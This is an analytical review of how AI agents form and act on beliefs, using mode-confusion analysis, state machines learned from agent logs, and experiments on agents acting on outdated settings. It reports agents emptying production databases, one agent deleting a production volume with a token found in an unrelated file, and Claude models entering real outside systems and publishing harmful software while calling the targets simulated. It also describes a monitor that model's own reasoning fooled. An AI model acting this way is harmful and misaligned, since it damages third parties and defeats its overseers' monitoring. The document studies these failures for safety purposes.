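An AI agent's system prompt and tool descriptions are its closest equivalent to an operator's manual. The system prompt is the standing instructions at the start of the agent's record, and the tool descriptions explain what each tool does and what input it takes. The agent may also open longer documentation as it works. An analyst can turn these texts into a state machine, much as Rushby turned the 737's training manual into one of his two mental models.

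The wording of a tool description can determine which kind of fault the analyst finds. Suppose an agent has a tool that runs the database reset script:

| Tool description | Rule it teaches | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Empties the test database" | Running the script always deletes test data | The rule is wrong whenever the setting names production |
| "Empties the database named in the settings file" | The effect depends on the setting | The rule is right, but the agent's reading of the setting may be outdated |

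An analyst knows exactly which instructions the harness sent the agent, whereas a pilot may not have read the whole manual. But the agent also has knowledge from its training, such as what scripts with similar names usually do, and the analyst can't tell from the instructions whether the agent will follow them or that knowledge. The instructions also don't contain the agent's current belief, so the analyst has to add a rule to represent it, for example that the agent believes the latest value in its record. This rule is reasonable, but it can be wrong if the agent overlooks the value or the harness has removed it to save space.

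Tool descriptions can also be too general to show what a task depends on, which is why Lilienthal and Hong's monitor missed most of the vulnerable sequences.

### State machines learned from logs

An analyst can also work backwards from what the agent has done. Suppose an agent's log contains two runs:

1. Read the setting, wait for approval, wipe the database.
2. Read the setting, wait for approval, read the setting again, wipe the database.

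A learning program first arranges the runs in a tree, with one state for each distinct beginning. Both runs begin with "read, wait", so they share those states and then branch. The tree has six states, including the start, and allows only the sequences in the log.

The program then merges states. One simple method merges all the beginnings that end in the same action:

| Merged state | Beginnings it contains |
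|---|---|
| Start | No actions yet |
| Read | "Read" and "read, wait, read" |
| Wait | "Read, wait" |
| Wipe | "Read, wait, wipe" and "read, wait, read, wipe" |

The four-state machine now contains a loop, because the agent can go from reading to waiting and back. It also allows "read, wipe", a sequence that appears in neither run. This generalisation lets the machine follow new logs that differ slightly from the old ones.

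Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, used this method on twelve public datasets of agent logs, from tasks such as fixing software, browsing the web and serving customers. They also dropped any transition that occurred only once, unless it was the only way out of a state. The resulting machines had between 7 and 43 states, and each took less than a second to build. On logs that were not used to build them, the machines could follow at least 99.7% of an average run.

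On the eight datasets with real logs and recorded outcomes, the machines rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled, so they were not simply accepting every run. They rejected fewer of the runs from which the researchers had deleted one step, between 61% and 98%. An agent that fails to reread a setting before acting also leaves out a step.

These machines describe what an agent does, and an agent with an outdated belief often does the same things as one with a true belief. In the database example, both agents read, wait and wipe. Cho and colleagues found that how well a run fitted the machine barely predicted whether the run succeeded. They predicted failure much better by adding details such as how often the agent visited each state, how many errors it met there and how unusual its transitions were. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their best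 score was 0.94. This method may be useful for flagging likely failures, but it doesn't show what the agent believed.

The simple merge also discards the information needed to represent a belief. Suppose the log distinguishes "read dev" from "read prod". An agent that has read either value enters the same "wait" state when it waits for approval, so the machine no longer records which value the agent read.

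A more selective merge can keep that difference. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm called Alergia, which merges two states only if what follows them is statistically similar. If agents usually wipe the database after reading dev and stop after reading prod, then with enough runs Alergia would keep two separate waiting states.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues studied an agent that tries to gain administrator rights on deliberately vulnerable computers. They recorded 20 runs on each of 12 machines and had a language model sort the commands and their results into categories before the Alergia algorithm merged the states. The learned models for two of the machines had 57 and 41 states, and they cut each to seven states to explain how the agent succeeded.

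In one simple case, the agent found that its account could run any command as administrator. It used this permission immediately 30% of the time and otherwise explored further. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they don't know exactly why it kept exploring. It might have doubted the permission, overlooked it, or been gathering more information first. A model of its actions looks the same whichever explanation is correct.

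The researchers tested the learned models by using them to suggest one command at a time to smaller language models. One of these, Ministral 14B, went from succeeding in 1 of 60 attempts to 23 of 60. This shows that the learned models contain useful strategies, but not that they describe the original agent's beliefs correctly. The study gives no accuracy score for them.

A further obstacle to using an ATLAS model in a mode-confusion analysis is that each state in the model combines an action by the agent with the computer's response, while the analysis needs separate models of the operator and the machine so that the two can differ. The logs also contain only what the agent did and saw, so the analyst would need a second log from the machine to include a colleague's silent change to the setting.

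A related method learns which steps a correct run must include. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, merged three successful runs of an agent that operates a computer through its screen, and kept the states that every route to success passed through. In a small test built around one missing software extension, the resulting model caught all 14 failures among 25 further runs. Such a model could require an agent to reread the setting before wiping the database, but it would still pass a run in which the setting changed just after the agent read it.

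### Testing the agent against a known state machine

An analyst who already has the machine model can test whether an agent tracks the same states. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised two such tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Both compare what a language model accepts after two different histories.

In the database example, suppose the system announces every switch and the agent may run the script only when the setting is dev:

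| History A | History B | Current setting | Correct treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read dev | Read prod, then see a switch to dev | dev in both | The same actions are acceptable after both |
| Read dev | Read dev, then see a switch to prod | dev in A, prod in B | Wiping is acceptable only after A |

The compression test uses pairs like the first row. It measures how often the model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. The distinction test uses pairs like the second row. It looks at the continuations that are valid after one history but not the other, and compares the model's set of these with the true state machine's set. Recall is the share of the true set that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's set that is correct.

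The tests use whole sequences of actions because checking only the next action can be misleading. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board. This failure to track the board shows up only in sequences long enough to fill a column.

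To try the tests, the researchers trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan:

| Routes in the training data | Next turn is legal | Same-state histories treated alike | True differences recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Almost 100% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | Almost 100% | 5% | 24% |
| Random routes | Almost 100% | 50% | 100% |

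The model trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for 99% of journeys. Random detours at 1% of turns reduced that to 69%, and detours at 10% of turns reduced it to 8%. The model trained on random routes still gave valid directions for 97% of journeys with detours at half of all turns. An operator with a poor model of the system can therefore perform well until something unexpected happens.

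Vafa and colleagues also gave seating puzzles to general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but it treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21% of the time. Those models are long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the tests can be run on any model.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for errors more directly. They trained 24 small models on chess games, then played legal moves against them to try to provoke an illegal reply. Against a model trained on ten million random games, random play provoked an illegal move in 67% of games, while choosing the move most likely to provoke one did so in 97%. Every model made at least one illegal move. The method resembles a model checker's search for a counterexample, except that finding no error would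 not prove there was none. The researchers could also decode a board position from each model's internal activity, but in most models that position had no causal role in the next move.

*Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) also uses chess, and evaluates a model's predicted position by the moves it would allow. This resembles a specification class, because an error in the position matters only to the extent that it changes what can happen next.

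*Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026) goes further and extracts a state machine from the model itself. Its algorithm queries the model for the symbols that can follow a chosen sequence, and adds a state whenever two sequences it had grouped together turn out to allow different continuations. In tests on small models trained on eleven artificial languages, it usually recovered the correct machine. Where a model had learned its language imperfectly, the extracted machine exposed strings that the model got wrong. Such a machine could be used directly in a composite model, but the method assumes that a finite state machine can describe everything the model produces. That assumption is much safer for an artificial language than for an agent that writes its own commands.

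*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) objects that Vafa and colleagues' tests don't suit open-ended tasks, which have no unique correct answer. An analyst can partly avoid this problem by testing only the part of the system with definite rules. For example, a request to "tidy up the project" has many acceptable answers, but the analyst can still test the agent on whether the reset script will empty production, a question with one correct answer.

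All of these tests put every relevant event in the model's history. If an agent sees the switch to prod and still runs the script, it has failed to update its belief. The tests can't cover a silent switch in the same way, because the agent's history is then the same whether or not the switch happened. They show how an agent uses the information it receives, but the analyst still has to work out what information it doesn't receive.

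### Asking the agent what it believes

The most direct way to find an agent's current belief is to ask for it. Yi and Song (2027) did this in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* to find out whether the harness affects the answer. They changed only the harness, keeping the task, language model, starting record and random seed the same.

One harness showed the model everything without filtering. The other five each changed what it saw or could do:

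- The structured harness summarised error messages and stated the task's progress explicitly.
- The risk-gated harness blocked dangerous actions.
- The repair-heavy harness recorded how earlier failures had been repaired.
- The verification-selective harness checked only some states.
- The cost-aware harness skipped expensive checks.

At each step, the model filled in a report on the task's progress and risk, the likely cause of failure, the known constraints, numerical forecasts and its recommended next action. It then simulated the next step and filled in another report, without carrying out any action. Yi and Song scored the difference between the final reports from 0 (identical) to 1.

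On eight coding tasks with three random seeds each, reports under the five altered harnesses differed from those under the unfiltered harness by an average of 0.39 to 0.48 after one to eight imagined steps. Much of this difference came from the constraints and recommended actions, which were almost completely different from the first step onward. The difference in the other items, which the authors expected to develop over time, was between 0.13 and 0.26.

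The near-total disagreement probably overstates how much the recommended actions differed. Yi and Song compared the first eight words or symbols of each recommendation, so two descriptions of the same action could count as different. When they sorted recommendations into six broad categories instead, disagreement fell to 28% among the quarter of report pairs whose other items differed least, and to about 60% among the quarter whose other items differed most. This suggests that differences in reported belief go together with differences in intended action, but both come from the same reports.

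The size of the effect is uncertain for two other reasons. Yi and Song don't report comparing different random seeds under the same harness, which would show how much the answers vary by chance. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the structured harness on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems. The average difference is about 0.61 in one set of results and no more than 0.37 in another.

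For a mode-confusion analysis, the main limitation is that the beliefs are forecasts about imagined steps, and the researchers did not check them against a real system. When two reports disagree, at least one is wrong, but the study doesn't show which. It does show that an analyst should question the agent under the harness it will use, because a mental model from one harness may not hold under another.

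An analyst could adapt the method to the database example by asking the agent, at each step of the run, which database the setting names, and separately recording the true value. The agent's answer and the true value would give the pair of believed and actual states that a composite model needs. Asking a person this question might prompt them to look at the setting again. With a language model, the analyst can ask the question in a copy of the record, which leaves the original run undisturbed. The analyst can also ask it in many copies to see whether the answer is stable.

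The old doubt about interviews remains, since an agent may state one belief and act on another.

### Has anyone analysed an AI agent this way?

No one appears to have published a mode-confusion analysis with a language-model agent as the operator. This finding is tentative because a study using different terms for the same idea would be easy to miss.

Each of the closest studies supplies part of what the analysis needs. Cho and colleagues and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues learn state machines from agents' behaviour, but those machines have no variable for belief. Yi and Song record beliefs, but don't compare them with the actual state of a system. Vafa and colleagues compare a model with a true state machine, but give the model every event. The workflow checkers for AI agents also leave out the agent's belief.

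A first study could be small. The analyst would take the rules from the tool descriptions and assume that the agent believes the latest value in its record. A model checker would then list the sequences in which this modelled agent acts on a false belief. To test the assumption, the analyst would run a real agent through the same sequences and compare its answers and actions with the predictions at each step. If the real agent reread a setting when the modelled agent did not, the mental model would be too pessimistic. If the real agent kept using an old value after a newer one had appeared in its record, the mental model would be too optimistic, and a search that found no mismatch would be weak evidence that the real agent has none.

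## How often do AI agents act on a fact that has changed?

In experiments published in 2026, AI agents acted on an outdated fact in anywhere from 0% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, the task and the wording of the request. In most of these experiments, the researchers made sure that an important fact changed, so the rates describe what agents do after a change. They don't measure how often such changes happen in ordinary work.

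### A setting that changes after the agent reads it

Rapoport's experiment, the source of the database example, most closely fits the model with one variable for the actual setting and one for the believed setting. Backslash sells security software for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents fail.

Rapoport ran Claude Code with two Anthropic models, Sonnet 5 and the stronger Opus 5. In each run, the agent first read a configuration file, and Rapoport recorded the value it saw. The file then changed through an everyday event, such as a branch switch or a saved edit, and the agent got no notice of the change. In the same session, Rapoport then asked for a routine job that depended on the value. Nobody was there to approve commands, so only Claude Code's automatic permission check could stop one.

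Rapoport scored the files the agent left behind and ignored its reports of what it had done. The "databases" were short text files, so Rapoport could check a wipe byte for byte. Each cell in the table covers twelve runs.

| What changed after the agent read it | Action on the old fact | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service began to require a login | Writes a production configuration with the login check off | 10 | 10 |
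| The owner replaced a leaked access key | Writes the old key into a deployment script | No key written | 12 |
| The database moved to a new host | Writes the old host into the connection code | 11 | 1 |
| The reset script's target went from dev to prod | Runs the script and empties production | 10 | 5 |

In the other seven database runs, Opus reread the setting just before acting, saw that it was prod and stopped. In the five runs where it emptied production, it restored the database file from version control. That worked only because the stand-in database was stored with the code, and a real one would not be. Sonnet reported the damage but did not undo it.

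Sonnet also avoided the outdated key without detecting the change. In eight runs it wrote a script that looks up the key each time it runs, so the script held no copy that could go out of date. In the other four it proposed an approach and asked before writing anything.

Control runs were identical except that nothing changed between the two steps. None of them wrote a wrong value, which is good evidence that the change caused the errors. In a batch that asked for the wipe directly, both control runs are uninformative because a permission rule blocked them before the script could start. The database figures in the table come from a different batch, in which the wipe was one item in a list of chores. The controls in that batch did run the script, and it never wiped the production database.

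Rapoport used the list because a destructive command on its own attracts more scrutiny, but gives no rates for that case. The 10 in 12 figure therefore applies to a wording that makes the danger easy to overlook. But the first chore was to note the current branch, so an agent that worked through the list in order saw that it was on the release branch before it ran the script. This gave it a reason to doubt its earlier reading.

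Rapoport warns that the rates move between batches, but the rates in the two examples given are close. Sonnet wrote the old database host in 5 of 6 runs in one batch and 11 of 12 in another, and Opus turned off the login check in 5 of 6 and 10 of 12. The small number of runs is a bigger source of doubt, since 10 failures in 12 are compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 98%, and 5 in 12 with about 15% to 72%. If the two models were equally likely to empty production, a gap as large as 10 against 5 would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. The gap on the database host, 11 against 1, is far too large to be explained by chance.

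A composite model would have contained the failing state in all four rows, because each row involves one fact with an old and a new value, like the setting in the database model. But the model checker would return the same counterexample for Sonnet as for Opus. The model would not show that Opus usually catches a changed host but always misses a changed key.

### The same fault in other tasks

University researchers have found the same fault with different tasks and models. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, gave agents 40 questions to answer from a folder of documents. They changed a fact in them, such as a date or a name, waited until the agent had read the changed version, and then restored the original. An agent that relied on its first reading would probably give the wrong answer.

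| Model | Correct when nothing changed | Correct after a silent change | Correct after a change with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 40 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Since the restored text was the true version, a model could sometimes have answered from its training, so these figures may understate the problem.

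The alert named the file that had changed but not what had changed in it. In Heymann and Degani's terms, the change is a masked event. The alert helped mainly when the agent reread the file. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 runs in which it reread a file after an alert, and in 6 of the other 22. Liu and colleagues also built software that corrects the old text in the agent's record, or removes it and makes the agent reread the file. With this software, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. The software does not correct any plan or summary that the agent has already based on the old text.

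The same model may recheck a fact in one task but not in another. In Kadu and colleagues' insurance task, Opus 5 reopened the policy in all ten runs without extra help, while Sonnet 5 did so in one of ten. In their clinic task, Opus followed the link to the current record in only one of the sixteen runs that supplied the link.

*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on planning tasks in a simulation of six real cities, where traffic, weather and opening hours can change while the agent works. In one task, the agent chooses a restaurant for a group, then the best choice becomes unavailable and another restaurant extends its hours. The researchers ran 149 such tasks with and without changes. The average success rate was 19.1% without changes, 5.7% when a change mattered to the task, and 4.0% when unrelated changes also occurred. The agents made 72% to 95% of their queries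 in the first third of the available time.

Among runs that had looked up a fact before it changed, 31% never checked it again and 69% did. Outdated beliefs explain only part of the drop, because most runs had never looked up the fact at all. Only 21% of all runs that reached an important change then made any query about what it affected, so at most about 30% (0.21 / 0.69) can have looked up the fact beforehand. The rest were missing the information rather than holding an outdated version of it.

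An analyst could include a restaurant's closure in a composite model as an event the agent doesn't observe, and the search would find the case where the agent books a table there. But the simulation has 1,376 places, so the analyst would first have to choose the few facts that a given task depends on.

Telling agents about the changes only partly solved the problem. Zhou and colleagues tested this with three of the models. Their average success was 21.9% when nothing changed, 7.2% when they had to find the updates themselves, and 16.3% when they were given every necessary update. Across all nine models, agents that had seen every important change still made the wrong final decision more than half the time. Outdated beliefs don't explain all of those errors, since the models failed most of these tasks even when nothing changed.

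### When the agent has seen the new information

In Rapoport's experiment, the agent had to look again to learn that its belief was wrong. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the new information is already in the record. In each of its 400 scenarios, a user tells an assistant something and later mentions a development that makes it out of date, without pointing out the change. For example, a user says they cycle to work every day, and months later asks for advice about a broken leg. Long stretches of unrelated conversation surround the two statements.

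The researchers asked three separate questions about each scenario, 1,200 in all:

- Does the model recognise that the old belief is outdated? ("Does the user still commute by bike?")
- Does it reject a request that presupposes the old belief? ("Since the user cycles every day, write a maintenance plan.")
- Does it act on the new state when the request mentions neither statement? ("Suggest a commute plan for this week.")

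In half the scenarios, both statements concern the same fact, such as the city where the user lives. In the other half, a change in one fact undermines another, as the broken leg does with the cycling. The table gives the scores for the two halves in that order.

| System | Recognises the old belief is outdated | Rejects the presupposition | Acts on the new state | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
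| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the nine models tested without extra software. When asked directly, it nearly always identified an outdated belief about a single fact, but it accepted the same belief 70% of the time when the user assumed it was true. These models date from early 2026 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to later models, but the gap is a reason to test recognition and action separately.

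Requests to agents often contain such presuppositions. Rapoport began the list of chores by asking the agent to tear down the "dev test environment", which assumes that the script points at dev. An agent that stopped had to contradict the user as well as its own earlier reading. Rapoport did not try a neutral wording, so we can't tell from the experiment how much this mattered.

Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM, which checks old memories for conflicts when new information arrives, rather than when somebody asks a question. It looks for both direct and indirect effects, and marks each affected memory as still valid, outdated, replaced or unresolved. "Unresolved" is close to the justified belief {dev, prod}, since it stops the assistant from relying on either value. Ordinary memory software did much worse than CUPMEM. LightMem, for example, retrieved the new statement for 77.5% of the requests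 with a false presupposition, but still failed on 99% of those. CUPMEM improved least at acting on the new state, where Gemini 3.1 Pro still did better.

A standard composite model would not contain these failures, because it would update the belief as soon as the broken leg was mentioned. To include them, the analyst would have to add a rule that lets the belief stay the same after a displayed event. The cycling case also needs a rule that connects injuries with commuting. An analyst can easily write down that a setting determines a script's target, but nobody could list every such connection in a person's life.

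Agents can also ignore evidence that arrives immediately after they act. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents that carry out chores in simulated households. In one case, an agent saw a knife on a table and then reasoned that it still had to find one. The researchers collected 100 cases of this kind and measured the belief behind each. They added a yes-or-no question to the agent's record, such as whether the key is in the box, and compared how strongly the model favoured each answer:

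`belief = (yes − no, with the record) − (yes − no, without the record)`

Here "yes" and "no" are the model's scores for those two answers. Subtracting the second difference removes any bias toward one answer that doesn't depend on what has happened. The researchers then reversed the sign if the true answer was "no", so a positive value always meant a true belief.

Before acting, the agents had no strong belief either way about the result. After acting but before seeing the result, they held a strong false belief about it. Seeing the result weakened this belief slightly, but they still held it. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia. The belief was a mistaken prediction that had never been true, so it was not strictly an outdated belief. But an agent that keeps a false prediction despite evidence against it might keep an outdated reading in the same way.

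When the researchers told the agents the true state, the agents' beliefs became correct and they completed more tasks. The researchers then had agents correct their own beliefs by predicting the result of each action, comparing the prediction with what they saw, and writing out an updated belief. This raised the success rate by an average of 3.3 percentage points when the researchers only changed a large model's instructions, and by 10.4 points when they trained small models to do it. On new tasks in one simulated household, a small model's success rate rose from 20.0% to 34.4%. Asking a model to reflect several times helped less than this procedure, even though it used more text.

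Wang and colleagues selected the 100 cases because the agent had ignored something, so we cannot use them to estimate how common belief inertia is. As with STALE, a composite model would contain the failing state only if the analyst built the model so that the agent could see an event and keep its old belief.

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents ignored useful information unrelated to any change. In 97.5% of attempts at one test, a model saw documentation for a command that would reveal the complete solution, but it used the command in only 0.5% of attempts. The household study is stronger evidence that agents fail to take in what they see, because an agent could have good reasons not to use such a command.

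### The PocketOS deletion

A real deletion of a production database resembles Rapoport's example but probably had a different cause. Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. In his account, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the Cursor editor hit a credential problem during a routine task in staging and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume, which held the production database and its backups. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

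The agent later told Crane that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. This explanation may be a plausible reconstruction, but the other evidence fits it. Writing for Railway, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the account and that the system deleted volumes immediately on request. Neither account mentions any change between the agent's last check and the deletion. The agent therefore seems to have misjudged what the token and the volume covered. This was a mistake about context rather than an outdated belief, because the belief had never been true. Reading Railway's documentation might have corrected it, but rereading an old value would not have.

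Railway later recovered the data and introduced a 48-hour delay before such deletions become final.

A composite model could have contained this failing state without any colleague changing anything. The deletion would affect staging in the agent's mental model but production in the machine model, so the two would diverge after a single action. To build that machine model, however, the analyst would have needed to know that the token could delete volumes. Crane, who had created the token to manage web domains, did not know this. A machine model based on Crane's understanding would have contained the same error as the agent's mental model, and the search would have found no mismatch. The analyst would also have had to let the modelled agent use any credential it could find, including one meant for another purpose.

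The incident gives no rate, since nobody has counted how many agents met a similar problem and left the storage alone.

### Why a possible failure may be rare or common

A model checker can show whether any sequence of events leads to a fault, but not how often agents reach it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) examines both questions for agents that share a memory. The fault occurs when one agent changes a value after another has read it and before that second agent saves a result based on it, the same gap as in the database example. A model checker found a counterexample with only five states. Khan then ran 300 sessions with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on three kinds of shared work. The fault appeared in 1% of sessions for one kind, 35% for another and 100% for the third. Khan designed the workloads at the two extremes to produce low and high rates,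 so none of these figures estimates how common the fault is in practice. They do show that its frequency depends heavily on how the work is organised.

An outdated reading does not always change an agent's decision. Khan also measured how often the decision would have been different with the current value. The frequency ranged from never, for an agent whose work did not depend on the value, to always, for an agent whose job was to assess it.

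How often a script will empty production depends on how often the setting changes between the reading and the action, and how often the agent then goes ahead without checking again. Rapoport's experiment measures only how often the agent goes ahead. If, for illustration, the setting changed in 1 of every 100 cleanups, then at the rates in Rapoport's table, 1,000 cleanups would empty production about eight times with Sonnet 5 and about four times with Opus 5. If the setting changed in 1 of every 10,000 cleanups, either model would probably complete all 1,000 without emptying production.

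An organisation could use its version history to estimate how often its settings change. It would have to measure the agent's behaviour again for each new model, and probably for each kind of request.

Experiments cannot replace the search, because a failure that never appears in a test may still be possible. Sonnet 5 wrote the old access key in none of twelve runs, but that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The search can determine whether the failure is possible, provided the model being searched is right. For example, the failure is impossible with the indivisible version of the reset script, and the agent's habits no longer affect whether production survives.

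## Does an AI agent act on the belief it states?

Mode-confusion analysis assumes that an operator's belief determines what the operator does. In the database example, the wipe rule can fire only when `believed` is dev, so an agent that learned the setting named prod would stop. A status line or an announcement protects the database only if agents behave this way. In 2026, several Claude models acted on real systems during security exercises while describing those systems as simulated or as part of the exercise. Researchers later edited the records of these runs and restarted the models to test whether a different belief would have changed their actions.

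### Two explanations of the same incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. In each, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional organisation's computer. The instructions did not say which systems were in scope. They said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

| Model | What it did | How it described the target |
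|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Entered an outside company's system, then stopped | A target for other contestants, inside a replica of the internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied and changed a real company's user records | A real company taking part in the exercise |
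| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside party's system and read personal information | Part of the exercise |

All four models were wrong about their context, and Mythos 5's mistake was also an outdated belief. The first systems it dealt with were simulated, and it kept describing its surroundings as simulated after it had reached the internet. The statement that it had no internet access, however, was false from the start.

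Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July and said the models had acted on real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported the same explanation. If that explanation were right, these would be ordinary mode confusions, in which a false belief leads to an action that would have been acceptable had the belief been true.

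In September, Anthropic revised this account and named two faults. The first is biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action. The second is recklessness, or a willingness to keep pursuing a task when this could cause harm. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Each fault breaks a different rule of the composite model. Biased reasoning breaks the read rule, which makes the operator's belief match what the operator has observed. Recklessness breaks the wipe rule, which lets the operator act only when the operator believes the action is safe.

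### Change the belief and see whether the action changes

When a belief and an action occur together, that doesn't show which caused the other. In a later experiment, Anthropic ran Mythos 5 150 times in a simulated exercise that had no solution within its stated scope. The model took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In each of those runs, it treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake in its written reasoning. The model may have acted because it believed this, or it may have chosen the action first and then used the belief as an excuse.

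To separate these explanations, a researcher can change the belief, hold everything else fixed and see whether the action changes. If r is the agent's record up to the moment of decision, the effect of the belief is:

`effect = P(act | r, believes simulated) − P(act | r, believes real)`

An effect of 1 means the belief fully determines the action, as assumed in the composite model, and an effect of 0 means the belief makes no difference to the action. This test suits language models because a researcher can restart a model many times from an exact copy of its record and change only one belief, which is impossible with a pilot.

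But a researcher can't set a model's belief directly. They can only change the text in its record, then check separately whether the belief changed, for example by asking. There are four possible results:

| Did the stated belief change? | Did the action change? | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The belief may drive the action |
| Yes | No | The belief does not drive the action, or did not change enough to matter |
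| No | Yes | The new text affected the action in some other way, perhaps as an instruction |
| No | No | The change was too weak to test anything |

### Mythos 5 acted when it thought the target might be real

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. It showed separate instances of the model each tool output from the incident, without the preceding record, and asked whether the output was evidence of a real system or a simulated one. The instances judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly labelled about 1% of them as real, described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

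Some of this gap comes from the method, because the separate instances had to answer a question that the original run could ignore. But even when the original run took a position, it called the output simulated about 98% of the time. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but something in its record led it to interpret it differently.

The researchers then restarted the model just before it committed to publishing the harmful software, after adding more realistic details to the preceding tool output. The share of runs in which it wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%.

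The belief seems to have changed without affecting the action, but a second measurement makes that change less certain. Anthropic also asked the restarted model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. Only 17% of answers said they might after the realistic evidence, compared with 10% without it, and the margins of error overlapped. These figures combine two points in the run, so they aren't directly comparable with the 11% and 88%. Still, reasoning that mentions a target might be real may not reflect a changed belief about the consequences.

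A stronger change did affect what the model did. The researchers added one line to the tool output saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

These results make sense if the belief can contain more than one possibility, as it did for the operator who believed {dev, prod}. Three kinds of operator would then respond differently:

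| Belief about the target | Careful operator | Reckless operator | Operator whose belief has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| {simulated} | Acts | Acts | Acts |
| {simulated, real} | Checks first | Acts | Acts |
| {real} | Stops | Stops | Acts |

In Anthropic's experiment, Mythos 5 most resembles the reckless operator. The realistic details moved it from the first row to the second, where a reckless operator still acts, and the unambiguous line moved it to the third. A careful operator acts only if the believed set is exactly {simulated}. An analyst can model a reckless one by changing that condition so that the operator acts whenever the set contains "simulated".

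The position of text in the record also affects the model's behavior. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing in its record, 55% when it had taken one turn since, and 40% after three turns. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anyone running the test therefore has to put both versions of the text in the same place, or an effect of position could be mistaken for an effect of belief.

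Anthropic used language models to classify most of the reasoning and answers, and its staff could not check every classification by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than single percentages, because a badly calibrated grader affects both conditions. The finding that the action rate did not change is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 45%.

The researchers also looked for beliefs that the model did not write down. They used a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity into a written description. Its descriptions indicated that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions for which the model's reasoning explicitly called it simulated. With a second tool, they found that words of doubt, such as "perhaps", were slightly more active inside the model when it called the environment simulated. The first tool can produce false descriptions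 and the second scores only single words, so Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own.

When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring programs on the incident, the program flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the claim in the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Without that reasoning, the program flagged about 50%.

### The internal research model stopped when its reasoning said "real"

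The internal research model spent much longer on the question. After its target shut down, it tested whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that this internet was a complete replica. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

Anthropic restarted the model from that moment and let it take up to ten actions. In some runs Anthropic changed the company's details, and in others Anthropic wrote the first sentence of the model's reasoning.

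| Change | Share of runs in which the model backed off |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Details changed to look fictional | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral sentence | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the environment is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins by saying the environment is real | 100% |

By the formula above, the inserted belief has an effect of 1, the highest possible. This is the best evidence from the incidents that a belief can drive an agent's action. However, a model tends to continue its own text consistently, which weakens this evidence. A first sentence stating that the company is real may prompt the model to consider stopping when it otherwise would not have. The rise to 14% after a neutral sentence suggests that the wording of the reasoning has some influence of its own.

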